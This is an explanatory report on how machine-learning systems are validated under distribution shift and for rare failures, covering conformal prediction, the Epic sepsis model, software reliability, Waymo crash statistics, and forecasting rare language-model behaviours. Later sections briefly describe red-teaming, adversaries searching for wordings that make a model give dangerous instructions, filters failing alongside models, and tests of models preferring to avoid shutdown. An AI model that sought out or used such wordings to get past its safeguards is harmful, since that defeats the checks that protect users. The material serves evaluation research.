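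Developers usually have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs, which requires many deployment inputs but no labels. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows that coverage can still fall well short of its target when some weights are very large. For example, if a region contains 5 percent of deployment cases but only 0.1 percent of calibration cases, each of those calibration cases has a weight of 50, and a few of them can change the threshold substantially.

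Wang and Goel therefore cap the weights while estimating them and raise the coverage target to compensate. In the example, a cap of 10 removes 4 percent of the total weight, so to get 90 percent coverage the developer would have to aim for about 94 percent, plus an allowance for estimation error.

The weighted guarantee still holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives a stricter target for developers who want assurance about the calibration set they have. According to *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), no check yet shows when estimated weights can be trusted.

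### A bound for unknown shifts

A developer who can't estimate the weights can still put an upper bound on the loss of coverage if the shift is small. Statisticians often measure the size of a shift by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If the distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is 5 percent, the probability that a prediction set misses the right answer can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

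Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a bound that also covers gradual drift. The developer chooses weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example to favour recent cases. If the cases are independent,

lost coverage ≤ 2 · Σ w_i·d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

where d_i is the distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. Suppose this distance grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step back in time. If the developer counts the latest 100 cases equally, coverage can fall by up to 10 points. With only the latest 20, it can fall by up to 2, although a threshold from so few cases is less reliable.

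Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on Australian electricity data. Its coverage remained close to the 90 percent target, while the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below that target for a substantial period.

This bound covers all three kinds of shift, including a changed relation between input and outcome. But nobody can measure the distance to future cases before they arrive, so the developer has to assume a limit on it.

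### Why reweighting can't repair a changed relation

Suppose a new treatment saves patients who would once have died, but the mix of patients is the same as before. All the input weights then equal one, and reweighting changes nothing.

In principle, the developer could weight each combination of input and outcome so that past survivors counted for more. But finding those weights requires knowing how often each kind of patient survives under the new treatment. The developer would need outcomes from deployment to know this, and could use those outcomes to measure accuracy directly.

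Theorists have looked for conditions under which accuracy on one data set implies accuracy on another. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that a classifier's error on new data is at most the sum of its error on the old data, a measure of how much the inputs differ, and λ, the lowest combined error on the old and new data that any single classifier can achieve. Calculating λ requires labels from the new data.

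In a second paper that year, Ben-David and other colleagues showed that learning can fail if either the difference in inputs or λ is large, even under covariate shift. To see why λ matters, suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The old cases lie at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and are all labeled "no". The new cases lie at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, and are all labeled "yes".

One fixed rule determines the label of every number, so this is covariate shift, and the old and new inputs are spread almost identically. Yet a classifier that always outputs "no" is right on every old case and wrong on every new one. The example is contrived, but developers can't rule out such a failure from the old labels and new inputs alone. They have to assume something more, such as that similar inputs usually have the same label.

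### Nickel's result on passively collected data

A random sample from deployment would make such assumptions unnecessary, but many developers use whatever data people happen to produce, such as ratings of the films they choose. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions, tests on such data can't establish accuracy for most of a large social system.

Film ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, with most cells empty. Nickel assumes that the table has a *rank* of at most k, which means that k numbers describe each user's taste, k numbers describe each film, and multiplying them in pairs and adding the products gives the rating. If a user has rated fewer than k films, there are fewer than k equations for the k numbers that describe their taste, so many different tastes fit the ratings equally well but imply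 different ratings for other films. Withholding some ratings as a test set doesn't help, because they come from the same few filled cells.

The proof also assumes that every table consistent with the data and the rank limit is equally plausible, and that the developer wants to know the accuracy over all cells, weighted equally. Finally, the number of ratings per user and per film follows a power law, so most users and films have few ratings. The share of users for whom a test can be valid then falls quickly as the rank rises. Using figures matched to Book-Crossing, a set of book ratings, Nickel calculates that this share is 58.8 percent at rank 10, 11.3 percent at rank 20 and 0.2 percent at rank 100.

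Collecting more data in the same way is a very slow remedy. In Nickel's example of a system with 10 million items, a randomly chosen item would take at least 2 × 10²¹ samples on average to appear once.

Nickel also fitted 100 tables of rank 50 to MovieLens 100k, a widely used set of film ratings. All matched the known ratings almost exactly. But on unknown ratings, the median difference between two tables was 23 to 49 percent of the full range, depending on the pair.

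This goes further than the *no free lunch* theorems that David Wolpert published in 1996. Those theorems show that no learning method is best when averaged over all possible worlds, including worlds with no regularities. Critics reply that the real world has regularities, but validation still fails in Nickel's worlds, which have a simple structure.

The assumption that all consistent tables are equally plausible is the easiest to dispute. If unknown values can be arbitrarily large, as Nickel allows, any test estimate has zero chance of being close to the truth. Real ratings stop at five stars, which limits the error. An analyst may also assume that someone who liked nine thrillers will probably like a tenth. Assumptions like these make the data more informative, but they can't be confirmed with the same data.

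A developer can also avoid the result by making a narrower claim. Tests remain valid for measuring accuracy on the kinds of cases people actually produce, and on users and films with enough connected ratings. Or the developer can pick user-film pairs at random and ask those users to watch and rate the films. A thousand such pairs would show how often a model correctly predicts whether someone will like a film, to within about three percentage points, regardless of the table's rank. Nickel recommends collecting data with users' help where the table is sparsest.

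Nickel also applies the argument to language models by treating facts as combinations of a subject, a relation and an object. The result then concerns accuracy over all such combinations, weighted equally. Few users need that, since most combinations correspond to questions nobody would ask.

### Accuracy and confidence under shift

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other distortion. Calibration got worse as accuracy fell. Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images helped much less on distorted ones, and ensembles were the most robust. In 2021, Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported that calibration deteriorated less under shift in recent network designs than in earlier ones.

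When deployment data differ from the test data, accuracy often falls in a regular pattern. When Recht's team tested existing models on a new ImageNet test set, the models' ranking by accuracy stayed nearly the same. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found this pattern in several other image tasks, including satellite photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras. When they plotted the models' accuracies on the old data against those on the new data, using a suitable scale, the points lay close to a straight line. A developer who knows this line from other models can use a new model's accuracy on the old data to predict its accuracy on the new data.

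There are important exceptions. Miller's team found a much weaker relation for tissue slides from a different hospital and for some kinds of image distortion. A model may also learn a shortcut that stops working, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Exploiting that shortcut better raises its score on the old data but lowers its score on pictures of cows on a beach.

Averages can hide such failures. In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues examined benchmarks that seemed to follow the straight-line pattern and found large subsets of the new data in which models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the new cases.

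### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Labels from deployment can be expensive or arrive late, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from a model's outputs alone. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of its labelled test cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90 percent of all the test cases. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 80 percent of new cases, ATC estimates the new accuracy at 80 percent.

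Another approach estimates accuracy on new data from how often models agree with each other, which a developer can measure without labels. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that when models' accuracies on old and new data lie on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often lie on nearly the same line. The developer can therefore use the line for agreement to estimate the line for accuracy.

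These estimates can be accurate. On distorted images, *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* reports that ATC estimated errors more accurately than its own weighted conformal method, although ATC has no general guarantee under covariate shift. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, added uncertainty intervals to estimates of this kind. They trained a model on many examples of artificial drift to predict how far off an accuracy estimate would be. The resulting intervals beat the alternatives they tried, but they tested the method only on simulated covariate shift.

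None of these methods can detect a change in the relation between input and outcome if the inputs stay the same. The model's outputs would also stay the same, and so would the estimate, however many predictions had become wrong. Accuracy may therefore have fallen even when the estimate is steady, though a falling estimate is still a good reason to collect labels.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's severe reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

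In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an *external validation* of the model, which is a test on data other than the developer's. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes during these stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they evaluated, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

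University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients doctors already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. The drop from Epic's figures doesn't measure distribution shift alone, because the two tests measured different things.

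Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In a study of nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

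Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The table shows the results when each site sets its alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

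| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold needed | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases. The last column also depends on how common sepsis is. Although MetroHealth has the best AUC, it has more false alarms per real case than Oregon because a far smaller share of its patients have sepsis. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon and nothing else changed, about half of its flagged visits would be real cases.

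*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was used.

The mix of patients affected the AUC even more. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all visits were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3 percent of those patients had sepsis. These patients are easy to rank as low-risk, which raises the overall AUC. A hospital that tested only admitted patients would get a lower AUC from the same model.

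### Testing forward in time and at several sites

Both studies of the second version were *prospective*, meaning that the model scored patients as they arrived, before anyone knew the outcome, using the incomplete records available at that moment. This can reveal problems that a test on finished records misses. For example, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The Michigan study excluded 30 percent of visits with sepsis for this reason, so the 60 percent detection rate doesn't include them.

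Prospective tests can still be biased if clinicians see the predictions. In the study by Wong and colleagues, an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large bias less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

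Testing at several sites shows how much performance varies between them. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the AUC at each of the four hospitals has a margin of error of about 0.01, but the AUCs differ by up to 0.10. For predicting performance at a new hospital, the study's effective sample size is therefore closer to 4 than to 227,091. If the hospitals' AUCs were random draws from a normal distribution, the 95 percent prediction interval for a fifth hospital's AUC would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

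Few newer medical models have had such tests. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that simulate how a patient's condition develops, and found that most studies used only past records, covered a single task or had not reached clinical use. Delphi-2M, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, is one large exception to purely local testing. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 people in Britain and tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters.

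Local results can also go out of date as treatments and patients change. Dutta and colleagues checked performance week by week and found no decline, but their study lasted less than six months.

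## Can testing show that a serious failure is rare enough?

The Michigan study of the sepsis model included about 1,700 missed cases, enough to measure how often the model failed. Failures that kill someone or reveal how to make a weapon may be so rare that none occur during a test. The strength of the evidence that such failures are rare then depends mainly on the length of the test.

### The rule of three

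Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, a statistician finds the p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

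If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

A system that is ten times better than required can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in three million trials. After one failure, the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

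A failure rate of one in a million may also be too high. A system that fails at that rate will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the three million trials are 3,000 variations on each of 1,000 situations, and whether the system fails depends only on the situation. The test then provides only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate is 0.3 percent instead of one in a million. The rule also applies to only one fixed version of the system. A developer who finds a failure and retrains the model has a new system and, strictly speaking, has to start the test again.

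### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and other critical systems. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that such systems often need to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that the work began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running continuously.

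Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and examined two possible ways around it. One was *reliability growth models*, which fit a curve to the times between failures as programmers remove faults, and extend it into the future. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need too much testing.

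The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a fault in one version would be outvoted by the rest. If two versions each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one input in 100 million. But some inputs are hard for every team, which makes the versions more likely to fail together. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails independently on 1 percent of those and on no others. Each version still fails on one input in 10,000, but both fail together on one in a million, 100 times as often as if all their failures were independent.

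Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can't establish that failures are independent at such low rates. Showing that joint failures are as rare as one in 100 million takes about 300 million trials, as many as testing the combined system directly. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that using several versions improves reliability, but that there is no agreement on how much.

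The same mistake is easy to make with a language model and a filter that checks its answers. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, the combined rate seems to be one in ten million. But the requests that lead the model to give dangerous answers may be oddly worded ones that also confuse the filter. If the filter misses a tenth of those answers, the combined rate is one in 100,000.

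### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with the test results.

With no prior knowledge, the result is discouraging. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

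A system that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of a second failure-free year. Littlewood and Strigini used this kind of calculation to show that a clean record is weak evidence of reliability over much longer periods.

Strong prior evidence can help a great deal, but only against some faults. Suppose engineers have checked a program thoroughly and are 90 percent sure it has no dangerous fault. If a fault would cause a failure about every 10,000 hours, then 50,000 hours without a failure reduce the probability that it exists from 10 percent to 0.07 percent, because it would almost certainly have caused a failure by then. If the fault would instead cause a failure only once in ten million hours, the same test leaves its probability at almost 10 percent. The test makes frequent failures very unlikely, but any claim about very rare ones still depends on the engineers'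 prior judgement.

Developers of conventional software can base that judgement on formal proofs and on the record of similar programs. Developers of learned models have less evidence, since they usually lack a full specification to prove the model against.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the standard's most demanding level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

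### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

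That calculation assumes perfect performance. If the cars kill people at the human rate, estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. That would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

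At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in five American urban areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes the IIHS's method.

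| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's analysis) | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury (Waymo's analysis) | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 200 | 64 | 68% | 59–75% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes and assume that the human rates are exactly right. They show that chance can't explain the gap, but with only three serious crashes, the range for the true rate is wide.

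Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it says it still has too few miles to compare deaths, and it publishes no separate figure for them. The 275 million applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The units also differ, because Kalra and Paddock counted deaths while Waymo counts its vehicles that are involved in crashes. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

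### Disputes over the human baseline

Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the human crash rates. Companies must report very minor incidents, while people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It gives no interval for this correction, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

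Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They decided that only 22 percent of the 736 crashes would have been reported. These judgements are subjective, and the interval in the table doesn't account for that. Teoh and colleagues also say the method will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

The estimated reduction in crashes depends even more on where the human drivers in the benchmark drive. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, although its own crash rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so most of the difference in the reductions comes from the benchmark. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports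 a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, and a crash rate 4 percent above the human rate in Austin, where there were few crashes. IIHS counted less serious crashes over an earlier period. It also used human drivers from the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crowded districts have more crashes.

Some critics also argue that a comparison with average human drivers, some of whom are distracted or drive old cars, mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted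 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Better cars therefore explain little of the gap. Nobody has made the equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Comparing the types of crash avoids the need for baseline mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports driverless crashes, including those that don't publish their mileage. If one type becomes much rarer, its share of all crashes falls. The results agree with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But shares can't show whether a fleet is safe. In Waymo's own figures, rear-end crashes make up 48 percent of injury crashes, compared with about 17 percent for human drivers, even though the rate of rear-end crashes fell by half.

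The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is strong, because an independent group found a large reduction with different methods. It doesn't cover freeways, snow, or other companies, most of which publish no mileage. It also combines data from many versions of the software. Waymo collected the data after it had begun carrying passengers, so the results don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

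### Making rare failures common in simulation

Before release, a company can drive many more miles in a simulator, but even there most of the miles are uneventful. With *importance sampling*, engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. If f(x) is the real frequency of situation x and q(x) is its frequency in the simulation, the estimated failure rate is

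(1/n) · Σ f(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the runs that failed

These are the same kind of weights that correct a test set for a different mix of patients.

Suppose a simulator varies only the speed at which a pedestrian crosses the road, speeds follow a bell curve, and the car hits anyone whose speed is more than 5 standard deviations above average. The failure rate is then 0.29 per million runs. With ordinary sampling, engineers would need about 350 million runs to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value. If they centre the simulated speeds on that threshold instead, about half the runs fail, and roughly 570 runs give the same precision.

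The saving depends on knowing f, the real frequencies, in a range with hardly any data. If the spread of real speeds is 10 percent larger than the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is almost ten times their estimate.

Engineers also have to know roughly which conditions cause failures. Suppose the car also hits anyone more than 4.75 standard deviations slower than average, because it mistakes them for a fixed object. These failures are over three times as common as the others, but a simulation centred on fast pedestrians will almost never produce one. The estimate will leave out 78 percent of the failures, and its standard error will still look small.

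In *adaptive search*, a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, so engineers don't need to know the danger point in advance. In one version, *subset simulation*, the program runs 1,000 random situations, keeps the 100 that came closest to a crash, and generates 1,000 new situations by varying those in a way that preserves their relative frequencies, then repeats the process. If each round moves into the most dangerous tenth of the one before, the program reaches situations with a probability of one in a million after six rounds, or about 6,000 runs.

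This assumes that a search can find crashes by following near misses. A car that fails to detect a white lorry against a bright sky may drive perfectly until it hits one, so the search has no near misses to follow. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead guided the search with a program trained to predict failures from those of earlier, weaker versions of the system. That method works to the extent that the final version still fails in similar situations. Other searches look for the worst case they can find. They are good at discovering faults, but finding a fault this way doesn't show how often the system fails, and a search may find nothing only because its method was poor.

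All these rates come from the simulator, and they apply to the road only if someone has validated the simulator against real driving. Engineers can compare braking distances and the frequency of near misses in simulation and on the road, but they can rarely compare crash rates, because real crashes are too infrequent. An adaptive search makes this problem worse because it moves towards extreme situations, where the simulator has been checked least, and it may find errors in the simulated physics instead of in the car.

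Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The company reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Even with an accurate simulator, such a test covers only crashes that human drivers have had. In 2023, a car operated by Waymo's former competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Reconstructions of human crashes might not include anything similar.

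### Forecasting from the tail

A language model can answer the same question safely on one run and dangerously on the next, so a developer can measure how close each question comes to causing a failure, even if none has occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, uses these measurements to forecast failures among many more questions than it tests.

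They begin with the probability p that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. *Extreme-value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions the logarithm of the share of questions above a high score falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This implies that −ln p for the worst of n questions falls as a power of n.

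Suppose the worst question in 100 has −ln p = 16, a probability of about one in nine million, and the worst in 1,000 has −ln p = 8, or about one in 3,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves −ln p. The worst question in 10,000 should then have −ln p = 4, a probability of 1.8 percent, and the worst in 100,000 should have −ln p = 2, or 13.5 percent. A test that asked each of 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have found no failures.

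Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their versions before post-training. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

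The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors involve tiny probabilities, since the forecast and true probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average.

Those tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a developer can calculate directly. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues asked each of 10,000 questions 100 to 500 times and checked the answers for a keyword that would make them useful. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any question would produce such an answer more than half the time. This approach requires a lot of sampling, and by the rule of three, even 500 harmless answers to a question still allow a failure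 probability of up to 0.6 percent.

The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics including avoiding being shut down. Where no instructions in the test set had made the model prefer the unwanted answer, the method's forecast of the highest probability of that answer was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

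A developer can combine such forecasts to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all questions. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single question is likely to produce a dangerous answer. If each of a million questions has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, about ten will.

The forecasts also depend on the line staying straight beyond the data. With only ten points, a different random sample of questions can change the slope. The tail may also contain something the sample missed. If one question in a million is in a language for which the model had little safety training, a test of 1,000 questions will probably include none of them, and the line will describe only the languages in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that later questions come from the same population as the test questions, an assumption that fails if people adapt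 their questions to the model.

They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from thousands of questions to billions would span about six, though they suggest this requires only slightly more extrapolation. In a related experiment, their forecasts were slightly too high, and this bias grew with the distance extrapolated. They also give no uncertainty intervals for individual forecasts, so a developer can't yet tell which ones have large errors.

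Importance sampling could make it possible to measure the underlying probabilities with less computation. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used it to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare word, and it did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity. They used artificial input distributions, so they knew exactly how often each input would occur. Developers of commercial models don't know how often users will ask each question, but they can refit the line as real questions arrive, so that each new forecast has to extrapolate less far.

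## Can general-purpose models and AI agents be validated this way?

Most of the tests described so far start from a defined set of cases, such as the scans a hospital takes in a year or the miles a fleet drives in one city. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no such set. Customers use the same model to translate letters, write software and draft contracts, and after release they find uses nobody planned for. *AI agents* are language models connected to software that lets them run programs, browse websites or send messages. They are even harder to test because they have to work with the results of their own earlier actions.

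### No defined set of cases

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that developers of generative AI often leave its range of uses open on purpose. This distinguishes it from computers and medicines, which people also put to unplanned uses. Without a defined range of uses, testers have nothing precise to measure and fall back on vague targets such as "general intelligence".

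A success rate means little unless the mix of tasks is stated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents complete 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs on their own, 35 percent of those that involve launching them, and 25 percent of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models. If 80 percent of a team's tasks are monitoring and the other two kinds make up 10 percent each, the agents will complete 69 percent of its tasks on their own. If writing that code makes up the 80 percent instead, they will complete 31 percent.

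Reweighting corrected for a different mix of patients, but it doesn't help here because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the mix of tasks and can't test every kind of task in it.

An agent's score depends on its *harness*, the software that passes information and actions between the model and its surroundings, so it can be unclear what system a test measured. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with one harness and 62.7 percent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. A customer who uses a different harness can't rely on either score.

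### Work that no program can mark

Testers can check computer code by running it and a sum by comparing it with the known answer, but they have no such check for a business plan or a choice of research topic. Even code that passes every automatic test can be too confusing to maintain. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

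*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, includes new results on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

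Such tests compare a model's output with the opinions of a few experts, who may disagree. If a model agrees with one expert as often as a second expert does, it may be as good as the second expert or better than both, and the test can't show which.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest splitting a vague target into parts that testers can measure separately. For misinformation, they would check whether a model's statements are true, run experiments on whether people believe them, and study how the statements spread. The last two require studying people as well as the model. A survey that Weidinger and colleagues cite found that fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

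### Inputs chosen to cause failure

A random sample of ordinary requests can't represent users who are trying to make a model fail, because those users choose their requests in response to what the model does. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a model to give instructions it should withhold. Ordinary users will rarely come across such a wording. Someone who tries 10,000 random wordings has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and someone who learns from each attempt will need fewer. If that person publishes the wording and it works every time, the failure rate among people who copy it is 100 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

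Developers therefore employ *red teams*, who attack a model before release. Their results show how much effort a successful attack took. If a team finds no successful attack in 100 hours, the rule of three doesn't apply, because those hours aren't a random sample of what future attackers will try. The result shows only that this team, with its skills and methods, didn't succeed in that time.

### Errors over a long task

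An agent's mistakes also change the conditions it faces later. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents often struggled more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

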